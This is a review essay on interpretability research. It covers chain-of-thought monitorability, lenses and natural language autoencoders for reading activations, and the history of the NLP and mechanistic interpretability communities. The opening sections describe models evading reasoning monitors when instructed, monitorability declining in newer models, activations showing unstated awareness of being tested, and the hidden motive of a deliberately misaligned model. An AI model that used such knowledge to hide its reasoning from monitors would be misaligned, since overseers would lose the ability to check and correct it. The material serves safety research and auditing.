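In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that reasoning models cannot easily control how they write their reasoning, which makes it hard for them to hide anything from a monitor. By September, OpenAI was reporting a "substantial decrease" in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra compared with previous models, according to documentation quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*,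 points out that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had co-written the 2025 paper that asked developers to measure and report monitorability.

OpenAI qualifies these results in its safety overview for Astra. It obtained most of them by instructing the model to evade monitoring, and Astra broke safety restrictions less often overall than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI found no sign of reasoning concealed inside unrelated text, which suggests that evasion is mainly a risk on tasks that need little reasoning.

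Lindsey noted, when explaining the team's new priorities, that Anthropic had reported a similar trend. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines two abilities that could make monitoring harder. The first is a model's ability to solve problems without writing out the steps, and the second is its ability to control what it writes, which would let it leave out whatever a monitor looks for. Better text prediction in pre-training and some architecture changes improved the first ability, while reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase the second. These causes seem hard to avoid because all four are ordinary parts of building a stronger model. The two abilities are imperfect proxies for monitorability, but OpenAI expects monitoring to become harder as models improve. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*,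 Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) draw on the UK AI Security Institute's tests of unreleased models and report that many properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they expected.

Developers may be able to reverse part of this. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward a model for reasoning that is informative about its output. Their method uses no monitor during training, so the model does not learn to evade one. It restored some monitorability in three models whose earlier training had made their reasoning less useful. Hase and colleagues' leakage problem could return here, because reasoning that simply gives the answer is also informative about it. It is therefore more encouraging that monitors and probes also became better at predicting unsafe responses.

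### Reading words from a hidden state

If models write down less, researchers can try to translate the activations instead. The simplest method, the logit lens, needs no training. A pseudonymous blogger, nostalgebraist, introduced it for GPT-2 in *interpreting GPT: the logit lens* (2020). The lens applies $W_U$, the matrix that turns the last hidden state into token scores, to the hidden state from an earlier layer $\ell$:

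$$p_\ell = \operatorname{softmax}\big(\mathrm{LN}(x^{\ell})\, W_U\big)$$

LN is the model's final rescaling step. The calculation converts one hidden state into a probability for every token. For the text "The Space Needle is in downtown", a researcher could see at which layer "Seattle" becomes more probable than every other token.

The lens reads earlier layers as if they represented words in the same coordinates as the last one. In early layers the top tokens often look like nonsense, which may mean that the model has no prediction yet or that the lens misreads it. Belrose and colleagues (2023) therefore built the tuned lens, which adds a linear translation for each layer, trained so that its output matches the model's final prediction. This fixes many misreadings, but as with probes, the translation may itself learn to predict something the layer has not computed. The J-lens that Shone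 and Dunlap used on neurons gets its translation from the model's gradients. In October 2026, Anthropic described an improved version, the J++ lens, which groups activations into clusters, computes a separate translation for each and mostly discards the clusters that give poor readings.

With any of these lenses, a researcher can test a reading by altering the hidden state along the direction for "Seattle" and checking whether the answer changes. But a ranked list of tokens doesn't show how they are related. "Test" and "user" near the top could mean that the user is running a test or has mentioned one.

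Patchscopes (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) uses the model to describe its own hidden states in whole phrases. A researcher takes a hidden state from one prompt and patches it into a second prompt, in place of the last item in a list such as "Syria: country in the Middle East, Samsung: South Korean company, x". The model then continues the pattern by describing what the hidden state represents. With "Diana, Princess of Wales", hidden states from the earliest layers led to a description of Wales, and those from slightly later layers led to a description of the princess.

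The model has not been trained to read vectors from its middle layers at this point in the input, so it may produce a fluent but wrong description. One way to catch this is to patch in a hidden state from an unrelated text. If the description stays the same, it came from the examples in the prompt.

### Training a model to answer questions about activations

LatentQA (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) trains a model to describe another model's activations in words. The researchers give a target model an instruction, such as to construct a paradox about quantum mechanics, and record its activations in the conversation that follows. They then fine-tune a second copy of the model to answer questions about those activations, such as how the assistant engages the user. They know the right answers because they wrote the instruction. Pan and colleagues could also use gradients to find a change in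 the activations that would produce a different answer, and then check whether the target model behaved accordingly.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues broadened the training in December 2025 and called the result an activation oracle. They added classification questions and a task that needs no labels, in which the oracle recovers nearby words from an activation. The oracles could answer questions about models fine-tuned to keep a secret, even though they had not been trained on activations from those models.

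The wording of a question can influence the answer, though. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) found that rewording a question moved an oracle's scores by up to ten percent in either direction. When asked why a model had answered as it did about bypassing electronic locks, one oracle produced an unrelated theory about memorable brand names. Researchers can catch some of these errors by varying the wording or asking the same question about unrelated activations. But outside the training data, they often have no correct answer to check against, the same problem lie detectors face.

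### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic removed both the question and the labels. Their natural language autoencoder (NLA) works like a sparse autoencoder in which, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) puts it, ordinary English replaces the learned dictionary. For an activation $h$ from a middle or late layer:

1. A copy of the model, the verbaliser $V$, receives $h$ in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description $z$ of at most a few hundred tokens.
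2. A second copy, the reconstructor $R$, receives only the description and produces a vector $R(z)$.
3. Training reduces the squared distance between the two vectors. The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient descent, and the verbaliser by reinforcement learning, because gradients cannot pass through the choice of words.

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2, \quad z \sim V(h), \qquad \text{variance explained} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2}$$

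Here $\bar h$ is the average activation. The loss does not require the description to be true or even readable. In early runs, some verbalisers wrote garbled text while the reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train both copies on Claude's summaries of the text leading up to each activation. After this step, the reconstructions explain 30% to 40% of the variance, and further training raises this to 60% to 80%. They also checked whether the two copies were communicating in a private code. Paraphrasing a description, shuffling its points or translating it into French made the reconstruction only slightly worse, so most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words.

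The descriptions have led to discoveries that researchers could confirm by other means. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before anything in the prompt suggested it, so researchers looked for and found faulty training examples in which only the question had been translated. In another case, a tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer is 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the tool's result. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand, and an attribution graph supported this.

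Researchers can also edit a description to produce a vector for activation steering. When Opus 4.6 was about to complete a couplet with "rabbit", they replaced the rabbits in the description with mice, ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activations. At a high enough strength, the couplet ended in "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

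Anthropic uses NLAs mainly to find what a model represents but doesn't write. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), descriptions of Claude's activations referred to an evaluation in 16% of runs of a test for destructive coding, although its written reasoning never did. The figure was 26% on a standard coding benchmark and under 1% in ordinary chats. A run counted if any of 50 sampled tokens had such a description, so the percentages depend on how many tokens are sampled and don't measure how strongly the model represented being tested. They still changed as expected when the researchers made the tests more realistic or steered the model towards or away from representing a test.

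In an auditing exercise, an agent with an NLA found the hidden motive of a deliberately misaligned model in 12% to 15% of attempts without seeing the model's training data. Agents with other tools found it in less than 3% of attempts.

### Fluent but false

The descriptions also contain false statements. One description, generated for a text on Korean historical records, named a source that the text does not mention. Researchers can catch such errors by checking the text, but they have nothing similar to check when a description says that the model represented a plan to deceive. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than details, and that statements recurring at several neighbouring tokens were more often true. They also deleted statements one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true statements worsened it more on average,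 but the results were too noisy to judge whether any single statement was true.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested that weakness directly. For 40 conversations, it compared the true description of an activation with descriptions of other activations, and the true one won all 320 comparisons. It won only 56% to 64% of comparisons with fluent descriptions that contained one, two or four false statements. Errors made by mechanically swapping words were no easier to detect, so fluent wording did not explain the result. The errors were hard to detect because the training loss rewards whatever helps tell one activation from another, and a description can do that while getting several facts wrong.

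Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* that, as training continued, descriptions became more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also gained unsupported details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, by contrast, had found a roughly constant rate of false statements. Lek and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the reconstructor producing a single vector. Two descriptions can fit quite different ranges of activations and still receive the same reward if those ranges have the same average. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, models the whole range of activations that a description could fit.

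*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) uses tests closer to the ones that chain of thought failed, including whether a description reveals that a hint misled the model or that the model made something up without saying so. Changes such as letting the NLA draw on several layers and positions improved the results and reduced false statements. Every score rose early in training, but some later fell.

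## How two research communities formed and met

Many of the methods described so far have two histories, one in papers at NLP conferences and another in forum posts and company reports. Saphra and Wiegreffe give the most detailed account of how this happened. Neither is a neutral observer, since Wiegreffe took part in the attention dispute and BlackboxNLP's *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP* (2023) lists both as reviewers for the older community's main workshop. But they discussed the history with Olah and Nanda, two of the best-known researchers in the newer community, and credit that community with making the field popular.

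### A workshop and a conference track

In 2016 and 2017, NLP researchers who studied what neural networks had learned often struggled to find an audience. The first BlackboxNLP workshop, in November 2018, gave them one. It immediately became one of the most popular workshops at Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) conferences. In July 2020, the ACL's annual conference added a track called "Interpretability and Analysis" to its main programme.

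Several studies from earlier sections first appeared at the workshop. In 2018, Giulianelli and colleagues showed how to use a probe to correct a network. Clark and colleagues presented their study of BERT's attention heads in 2019, and Geiger, Richardson and Potts presented interchange interventions in 2020. By the time GPT-3 appeared, this community had both correlational and causal methods, and a regular venue for debating them.

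### A word to set circuits apart from saliency

Chris Olah's team at OpenAI published the first Circuits article, on image models, in March 2020. They aimed to understand the "mechanistic implementations of neurons in terms of their weights". Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" for this kind of work. NLP researchers had occasionally used "mechanism" in a similar sense. Belinkov, for example, used it in his 2018 doctoral thesis for the algorithms inside a network.

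Olah said in 2024 that he had wanted to distinguish circuits from saliency maps, which many of his colleagues at Google Brain deeply distrusted. Shortly before he left for OpenAI, a senior colleague told him that "all interpretability is bullshit". Olah hoped that a new name would persuade people like this colleague to reconsider the subject.

The contrast made sense in computer vision, where saliency was the dominant way to interpret models. Vision also dominated machine learning as a whole. Saphra found that over three times as many papers at ICML 2020, a leading machine learning conference, cited the main computer vision conference as cited any ACL conference. NLP researchers also used saliency methods, but they relied more on probes, attention maps, and analyses of neurons and the geometry of hidden states.

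In December 2021 members of the Circuits team, by then at Anthropic, turned to language models. Elhage and colleagues defined mechanistic interpretability as reverse engineering, like turning a compiled program back into readable source code. The name now distinguished their work from a method that had never been dominant in NLP, and readers could not tell from it that an older community was already studying the internals of the same kind of model.

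### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four current uses of "mechanistic interpretability". Two describe methods and two describe people:

- **Narrow technical:** research that finds causal mechanisms inside a model. A causal mechanism is a function that turns some variables (the causes) into others (the effects), and here at least some of the variables must be internal to the model.
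- **Broad technical:** any research that describes a model's internals, with or without a causal test.
- **Narrow cultural:** any research by the mechanistic interpretability community.
- **Broad cultural:** any research on interpreting AI, especially language models.

Four papers from earlier sections illustrate these meanings in turn:

| Paper | Narrow technical | Broad technical | Narrow cultural | Broad cultural |
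|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vig and colleagues (2020), causal mediation in GPT-2 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Hewitt and Manning (2019), a probe for parse trees | no | yes | no | yes |
| Burns and colleagues (2022), a probe for truth without labels | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Ribeiro and colleagues (2016), LIME | no | no | no | yes |

The second and third papers both train probes on hidden states without intervening on the model, and they differ only in the column about community. Burns and colleagues' work came out of AI safety, and Barez and colleagues count it among the mechanistic studies with a safety motive. The NLP researcher Jacob Andreas wrote in 2024 that the difference between mechanistic and other interpretability seemed to be "mainly a distinction of the authors' social network".

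LIME counts as mechanistic interpretability only in the widest sense of the term, so that sense includes the kind of method Olah coined the term to exclude. Even the newer community no longer excludes saliency methods, since attribution patching uses the same gradients.

The cultural meanings are also hard to apply. Saphra and Wiegreffe classify a paper by how its lead authors entered the field, which does not work well for collaborations. Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, co-authored the paper on ROME, the method for editing facts. In a popular 2022 guide, Nanda credited that paper with activation patching and classed patching as mechanistic, but not ROME itself. He avoided a strict definition of mechanistic interpretability and wrote that the field "feels distinct" in its culture and research taste.

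### Forums, chat servers and closed workshops

Many of the newcomers had no background in NLP, and some had none in machine learning. They joined because they believed language models might one day threaten human survival and that understanding the models could reduce the danger. From 2021, a training programme called ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS) became an important route into the field.

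Until mid-2023 these researchers shared most of their work on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, on Discord and Slack, and at invitation-only workshops such as one at MIT in 2023. They seldom submitted to academic conferences or even posted preprints. Some argued against publishing at all, because a better understanding of models might help companies build more dangerous ones. Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan discussed this argument in a 2023 forum post.

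As a result, many NLP researchers did not know that a second community was growing. Saphra and Wiegreffe suggest that the newcomers may have misread the older group's absence from the forums as a lack of interest. Searching the academic literature would not have helped much. The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) found that research databases omit much of the newcomers' work because it appeared on blogs and forums.

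The newcomers also overlooked earlier work. Popular tutorials and reading lists on mechanistic interpretability often began their history of language models in 2021 or 2022, so someone who learned the subject from them could train a probe without having heard of control tasks.

### The complaints of 2023

In 2023 the first self-described mechanistic interpretability papers appeared at ICLR, another leading machine learning conference. One was the study of the indirect-object circuit. Closer contact with academia made the differences more visible, and NLP researchers began to complain on social media.

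Belinkov's remark about representation engineering was one of several such complaints. Andreas wrote that he was glad to see "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again". Michael Saxon wrote of a "contingent" of researchers on large language models who did not meaningfully engage with the ACL literature. Yoav Artzi wrote that one reported ability of language models was probably "not new", and Shauli Ravfogel, who had developed INLP, pointed out that another result had been "published in the past".

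These are short posts that Saphra and Wiegreffe selected, and nobody seems to have counted how often the newer papers left out relevant work. The serious complaint is more about mistakes than about credit. Probing researchers were using random baselines by 2019, but the corresponding test of SAEs came only in 2025. Saphra and Wiegreffe also observe that the newer probes and SAEs have the old problem of lacking causal evidence. The newcomers might have run these checks two years earlier if they had read the probing literature.

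### What the newcomers thought was new

The newcomers could answer that they had a different goal. Nanda (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability*, describes the field's core hypothesis as being that models learn algorithms people can understand, even though training does not reward them for making those algorithms legible. The researcher's job is to reverse-engineer the algorithms rigorously, without being misled by explanations that are convincing but wrong.

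Few BERT-era studies tried to work out the algorithm behind a model's behaviour. Probing papers typically showed only that some property was present in a layer. Geiger and colleagues did test whether BERT followed an algorithm, but they had to specify the algorithm first. Wang and colleagues instead started from a behaviour, identifying indirect objects, and recovered the circuit that GPT-2 small uses for it. They also reported where the circuit fell short of their own tests.

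Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, who write from outside both groups, report a similar defence, that detailed mechanistic explanations gave deeper insight into models than earlier work had. Both communities wanted to use such powerful tools responsibly, but the older one did much of its work out of curiosity about language, and catastrophic risk was mainly a concern of the newer one. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka therefore oversimplify when they write that the two shared the goal of AI safety. The difference affected what people studied. A well-controlled probe is enough to show that BERT represents parse trees, but researchers who fear a deceptive model need to know what it will do next.

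Saphra and Wiegreffe accept that the circuits approach was new and important in computer vision, but they think its goals and methods continued existing work once it moved to language. This seems right about the methods. It is less convincing about the goal of recovering whole algorithms from language models, which few earlier researchers had pursued, and none on the scale that Anthropic attempted.

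### Venues and habits

The two groups may also have drifted apart for reasons that had little to do with ideas. Both used probes and interventions, studied attention patterns and neurons, and argued about correlation and causation, but they published in different places and read different work. Until early 2024, the ACL restricted when authors could post a paper online around the time of review. The restriction suited anonymous reviewing, but it put off people who were used to sharing results as soon as they had them.

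ROME is good evidence for this view, because it supplied a "mechanistic" method and still counted as outside the field. The view explains the missing baselines less well. The probing papers were free online, and anyone who searched for criticisms of probing would have found them in minutes. Habit explains why people didn't look, but a group that prided itself on not fooling itself had a particular reason to look.

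### Sorting the charge of reinvention

"Reinvention" can mean that researchers failed to cite work they knew, or that they arrived at an old result independently. Critics may also use the word for work that adds something substantial to an old idea. The first two cases are hard to tell apart from outside, because a missing citation doesn't show whether the researchers knew of the earlier work.

Causal scrubbing is an unusually clear case of a method published without citing a precedent. Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed it in 2022. It tests a hypothesis about a network by swapping activations that should be interchangeable if the hypothesis is true. The method closely resembles Geiger and colleagues' causal abstraction. The Redwood researchers already knew that work and considered theirs importantly different, but they forgot to cite it in their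 forum post. Nanda, by contrast, overlooked a precedent for activation patching in his guide, although the ROME paper had cited it.

A forum post on Goodfire's neurons repeated a warning about datasets that Bolukbasi and colleagues had given five years earlier, probably as an independent rediscovery. In 2024 Tim Davidson complained that the community was also rediscovering curved structures in activation space, and recommended earlier work that would let people "skip some steps". Rediscovery wastes effort, though it has some value as replication when the second group did not know about the first.

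The origin of superposition is harder to trace. Before the Circuits articles, Sanjeev Arora and colleagues had used the word for word vectors that combine several senses, and machine learning researchers had been studying "entangled" representations since at least 2012. The early Circuits articles barely discussed that literature. Anthropic's 2022 paper covered it much more fully and added experiments on when a network overlaps its features. By then, researchers in the two literatures used different terms, so a search for "superposition" would miss most of the work on entanglement.

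The work on induction heads is the best example of later research extending the research on BERT. In 2019, Clark and colleagues and Kovaleva and colleagues both described BERT's attention heads individually. Olsson and colleagues later explained how two heads work together, and the result excited NLP researchers too.

SAEs fall in between, since they extended earlier NLP work on sparse coding mainly by scaling it up. The critics were therefore largely right about reading habits and baselines, but much less right about circuits.

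### Workshops from 2023 to 2026

BlackboxNLP's organisers tried to bring the groups together. Belinkov publicly asked mechanistic interpretability researchers to submit their work, even if they disagreed with other approaches, and the workshop's 2023 call for papers listed the subject as a topic. The workshop, held in Singapore on 7 December 2023, ended with an hour-long panel on mechanistic interpretability, according to its programme (BlackboxNLP, 2023). The organisers had invited researchers from the newer community to take part. At the panel, Nanda conceded that his community had tried to publish at general machine learning conferences but not at specialised NLP venues.

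The rest of the day's programme already mixed the two communities' work. Nanda, a leader of the newer community, presented a study with Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg that used linear probes, a method associated with the older community, on a model trained to play the board game Othello. Antoine Bosselut, an established NLP professor, used the newer community's label in the title of his invited talk, "From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Reasoning".

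The newcomers then started their own academic workshop, first held at ICML on 27 July 2024 (Barez, Chan and colleagues, *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*). The organisers included Nanda, Chan and the physicist Max Tegmark, as well as Mor Geva and Kayo Yin, who had published at NLP conferences. David Bau, Asma Ghandeharioun and Olah gave the talks. The announcement on the Alignment Forum, *mechanistic interpretability workshop happening at icml 2024* (2024), welcomed negative results and work that was not "traditional" mechanistic interpretability.

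The definition soon widened further. The 2024 workshop had described the field as reverse engineering the algorithms in neural networks. The second workshop, held at the NeurIPS conference in December 2025, invited any paper that improved researchers' ability to use a network's internal states to understand it (Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, 2025). This definition is close to Saphra and Wiegreffe's broad technical meaning and would have included the probing papers of 2019.

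Lee and Arcuschin Moreno report in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability* that over 600 people attended the NeurIPS meeting. They planned the third workshop, at ICML 2026, partly around a debate between "pragmatic" and "ambitious" approaches. In 2021, "mechanistic interpretability" had meant only full reverse engineering, which was now called the "ambitious" approach.

### Signs of convergence

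Researchers from the two groups also wrote papers together. Geiger, Nanda and others wrote one on how patching along a direction can create an illusion of understanding. In 2024, the year after his complaint, Belinkov worked with Samuel Marks, Bau and others on circuits made of SAE features. Such collaboration is better evidence of convergence than a shared label, which is easy to adopt.

The 2025 BlackboxNLP workshop listed mechanistic interpretability first among its topics and based its shared task on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. One of its few oral presentations was on Circuit-Tracer, a software library for finding circuits of features. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski wrote the Circuit-Tracer paper with Lindsey and Ameisen, who had led Anthropic's work on attribution graphs. Four years earlier, Anthropic had published its first transformer circuits research on its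 own website.

Barez and colleagues' 2026 survey is the two communities' most visible joint work. Its authors include Saphra and Geva, as well as Hassan Sajjad, who helped write two of the 2019 papers on neurons, and Belinda Li of MIT and Anthropic. The survey traces the history back well before the Circuits articles, to Geoffrey Hinton's 1986 description of interpretable neurons in a trained network and Jeffrey Elman's 1991 work tracking how a recurrent network's hidden states moved as it read a sentence. It concludes that scattered communities have increasingly converged under one term. That conclusion partly reflects the views of people who had chosen to work together, but this group would have been very unlikely to write a survey together in 2022.

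Both groups have also begun to worry about whether interpretability results can be reproduced. For its ninth edition, in Budapest in October 2026, BlackboxNLP (2026) created a special track for studies that try to reproduce them. The workshop asks for random baselines, effect sizes, and tests on new datasets and models. The accompanying BlackboxNLP reproducibility challenge lists seven references. Two are LessWrong posts, including one by Nanda and colleagues on how hard activation oracles are to use. The others include the 2021 paper on the interpretability illusion in BERT and the Othello study.

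### What still keeps them apart

When they presented their history at BlackboxNLP in November 2024, Saphra and Wiegreffe said that members of the mechanistic interpretability community rarely attended ACL conferences or BlackboxNLP, despite being invited. They also asked for a show of hands from each community, which suggests that the two were still distinct.

The separate meetings have continued, with workshops at ICML and NeurIPS and a regional series in New England that held its second meeting in Boston (NEMI, 2025). A researcher can now build a career in mechanistic interpretability without submitting anything to an NLP conference. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka believe that the dispute led to a productive dialogue, but that academics have not widely adopted the term "mechanistic" and many who do related work may not know it applies to them.

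The two communities also still have different interests. NLP researchers are more likely to use linguistics or automata theory, which studies what simple abstract machines can compute. The newer community pays more attention to how abilities emerge during training, although NLP researchers study this too. The newer community also tends to follow Anthropic's lead, as it did with SAEs. Researchers also still tend to start the field's history late, as the 2026 revival of research on neurons shows.

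## Why the field reorganised and what it now aims at

Interpretability researchers changed direction twice. Between about 2020 and 2023, a second community formed around work on circuits and features, alongside existing work on probes and saliency scores. From 2024 onwards, several leading groups set aside the goal of explaining whole networks and turned to problems they hoped to solve soon. Four things might explain these changes: concern about AI risk, money and jobs, the influence of machine-learning conferences, and dissatisfaction with findings that nobody could use. These explanations lead to different predictions about who changed direction, when, and what they worked on afterwards.

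### Concern about AI risk

The leaders of the newer community give fear of advanced AI as their reason for the change and choose problems that bear on dangerous behaviour, as we would expect if that fear drove it. Nanda, Engels and colleagues write that their main priority is for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can, to go well. They are unsure when AGI will arrive, but think it likely enough to come within two to five years that they favour work that pays off in that time. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, writes that mechanistic interpretability grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years.

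This explanation fits the older community poorly. For *From Insights to Actions*, Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) surveyed 138 NLP researchers and practitioners about interpretability and analysis. Asked why such work matters, 90% chose understanding what models can and can't do, 66% chose explaining models to users, and 59% chose making them more trustworthy. Someone could hold all these views without expecting a catastrophe. Half also valued interpretability because it could improve what models can do. Some people in the newer community saw that possibility as a reason not to publish.

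NLP researchers introduced causal mediation analysis and interchange interventions in 2020 to study gender bias and logical inference. Concern about AI risk brought in many of the people who later used such methods, but it did not produce the methods.

Worrying about AI doesn't lead everyone to interpretability either. In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one safety researcher recalled leaving interpretability out of a research agenda, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, because of doubts about the mechanistic approach. The commenter also blamed that approach's long dominance partly on excessive admiration for Olah. This is one critic's opinion, but people who feared advanced AI could have worked on testing or security instead, so their fear doesn't explain why so many chose to study circuits.

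### Money, jobs and access

The largest sums of money came too late to have started the reorganisation. If money had started it, jobs would have appeared first, and researchers would have followed and taken up the topics employers wanted. Longterm Wiki, a reference site on AI risk, reports that Goodfire raised $50 million in April 2025 and reached a valuation of $1.25 billion in February 2026. It estimates worldwide spending on interpretability research at $50 million to $100 million a year. By April 2025, the first Circuits article was five years old and the study of the indirect-object circuit was more than two.

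Smaller amounts of money mattered earlier, when OpenAI and then Anthropic paid Olah's team to work on circuits, and AI safety philanthropists funded organisations such as Redwood Research and the MATS training programme. Such funding has influenced who now writes the field's agendas. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) has contributors from Harvard, MIT and King's College London, and from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research, EleutherAI, FAR AI, METR and MATS, several of which did not exist when BERT came out.

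MATS connects newcomers with mentors at the large laboratories. Nanda, Engels and colleagues describe several projects they supervised there. In one, Constantin Venhoff and Iván Arcuschin studied what a model gains from being trained to reason. They found that the reasoning model differed from the original mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those in which it backtracks with "Wait". So they let the original model write the text and used the reasoning model only to decide when to backtrack. This combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's advantage. Arcuschin later helped organise the 2026 mechanistic interpretability workshop. Christina Lu, who led a MATS project under Lindsey, co-wrote Anthropic's paper on natural language autoencoders. Two careers are too few to judge the whole programme by, but they show that someone can enter the field without going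 through an NLP conference.

Laboratories also offer access to their models. Nanda, Engels and colleagues say Lindsey's team succeeded partly because it was among the first to look inside new frontier models and had private records of their training. For academics who had been unable to examine GPT-3's internals, such access may have mattered as much as the salary. Companies also help set the field's agenda. In August 2025, for example, Goodfire and Anthropic brought academic and industry researchers together to discuss the next five years of interpretability.

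This explanation is hard to separate from the first, because many of the work's funders feared advanced AI themselves. Still, careerism alone would not explain how openly some researchers have criticised their own work. Google DeepMind's team, for example, wrote that it had made "significant tactical errors" in its research on SAEs.

### The pull of machine-learning conferences

Many of the papers that defined large language models, including the GPT-3 paper, appeared at general machine-learning conferences such as NeurIPS and ICLR. If these conferences drew NLP researchers away, established authors should publish there more often than before, even when writing on the same topics.

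Jurgens (2026), in *The Future of NLP May Not Be at NLP Conferences*, tested this with about 63,000 papers on NLP topics from 2010 to 2026. The main analysis follows 4,181 authors who had published at least three such papers between 2015 and 2020 and were still active afterwards. It compares where each of them published in that period and in 2021 to 2026:

| Type of venue | Average change in an author's share of papers (percentage points) |
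|---|---|
| Main tracks of ACL conferences | −19.2 |
| Findings of ACL conferences | +14.8 |
| ACL workshops and resource conferences | −5.0 |
| ACL journals | +0.4 |
| General machine-learning venues | +8.6 |
| Broad AI conferences (AAAI and IJCAI) | −4.6 |

Most of the drop in the first row is explained by the second row, Findings, a second tier that ACL conferences introduced in 2020 for sound papers that miss the main programme. Across the first four rows, the ACL family lost about nine points, close to the gain at machine-learning venues. That gain may be slightly overstated, because Jurgens used a language model to identify NLP papers, and about a fifth of those it accepted from machine-learning venues were not about NLP.

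Authors might publish elsewhere because they have changed topics or because they now send the same kind of work to different places. To separate the two, let $w_t$ be the share of a group's papers on topic $t$, and $s_t$ the share of those papers that appear at machine-learning venues. With primes for the later period, the overall change is

$$\Delta s = \underbrace{\sum_t (w'_t - w_t)\,s_t}_{\text{topics}} + \underbrace{\sum_t w_t\,(s'_t - s_t)}_{\text{habits}} + \underbrace{\sum_t (w'_t - w_t)(s'_t - s_t)}_{\text{both at once}}$$

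Suppose 80% of papers are about grammar and 20% are about large models, and that 5% of the grammar papers and 20% of the large-model papers go to machine-learning venues. Later, the papers are split equally between the two topics, and the rates rise to 10% and 30%. The share of all papers at machine-learning venues then rises from 8% to 20%. Of that 12-point increase, 4.5 points come from the change in topics, 6 from the higher rates within each topic, and 1.5 from the interaction of the two changes.

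In the real data, habits accounted for 58% of the gain at machine-learning venues. The decline at ACL venues came mainly from topics, as authors moved into subjects that had always been less common there. The 58% figure depends on broad subject labels, and one label, "Artificial Intelligence", covered about 74% of the papers. A researcher who moved from parse trees to chatbots could therefore appear to have changed only conferences, not topics. Using 50 narrower groups, Jurgens found that authors who had moved away from ACL venues had changed topics more than those who stayed.

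Citations may have given researchers an incentive to publish at machine-learning venues. Papers there had about 75% more citations than the most similar ACL papers from the same year. The gap grew to about 118% when Jurgens compared papers by the same author, so it doesn't arise only because famous authors prefer those venues. New authors also shifted toward machine-learning venues. The share who published most of their first three first-author papers at ACL venues fell from 84% among authors who began in 2019 to 74% among those who began in 2024, while the share who started mostly at machine-learning venues rose from 5% to 21%. Jurgens warns that the data show where papers appeared, not what their authors intended.

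*Has ACL Lost Its Crown?* (Ma, Yao and colleagues, 2025) makes the pull look weaker. It examined 60,406 long papers from seven conferences between 2014 and 2024. The median paper at ACL's annual conference had 32 citations, close to the 35 at ICLR and above the 20 at EMNLP, another leading NLP conference. Fewer than 1% of ACL papers had no citations. The mean was much higher at ICLR (230) than at ACL (98), so a small number of very highly cited papers account for most of ICLR's lead.

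This comparison covers every topic at ICLR, including vision. It also leaves out Findings and workshop papers, which Jurgens counts as ACL publications. That may be one reason Jurgens found a larger gap.

### What the counts miss about interpretability

Neither Jurgens nor Ma and colleagues report separate figures for interpretability, but Mosbach and colleagues do. The number of interpretability and analysis papers at ACL and EMNLP rose 78%, from 90 in 2020 to 160 in 2023, the fastest growth among the tracks that existed throughout that period. Established authors may have been leaving while others replaced them, but the older community was not shrinking while the newer one formed.

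These figures stop in 2023, just as the newer community began to publish at academic conferences. Mosbach and colleagues also define the area broadly enough to include studies of a model's robustness or of what happens during pre-training, so a rise in the total may not mean a rise in work on activations.

They built their wider citation network of 185,384 papers from those published at the two conferences between 2018 and 2023 and the papers that cite them. For papers from other venues, they had to predict the research area from the title and abstract. Their classifier scored only 0.61 out of 1 on a measure of accuracy, partly because the areas overlap. It correctly distinguished interpretability papers from others 78% of the time on one set of test papers and 88% on another.

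The larger problem is that much of the reorganisation happened on forums and company websites, which none of these studies count. Jurgens's main group also excludes anyone who had published fewer than three NLP papers by 2020, and so leaves out most of the people who entered through AI safety. A better test, which nobody seems to have done, would take everyone who published at BlackboxNLP before 2021 and follow their topics and venues to the present.

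For now, the conference explanation accounts for part of the change in where NLP researchers publish. It does little to explain why work on circuits replaced work on probes, since either kind of conference can publish both.

### Findings that nobody could use

NLP researchers had their own long-standing complaint about interpretability: its findings did not help anyone build a better model. If this complaint drove the reorganisation, we would expect the people who know the work best to be the most dissatisfied and to move towards methods with practical uses.

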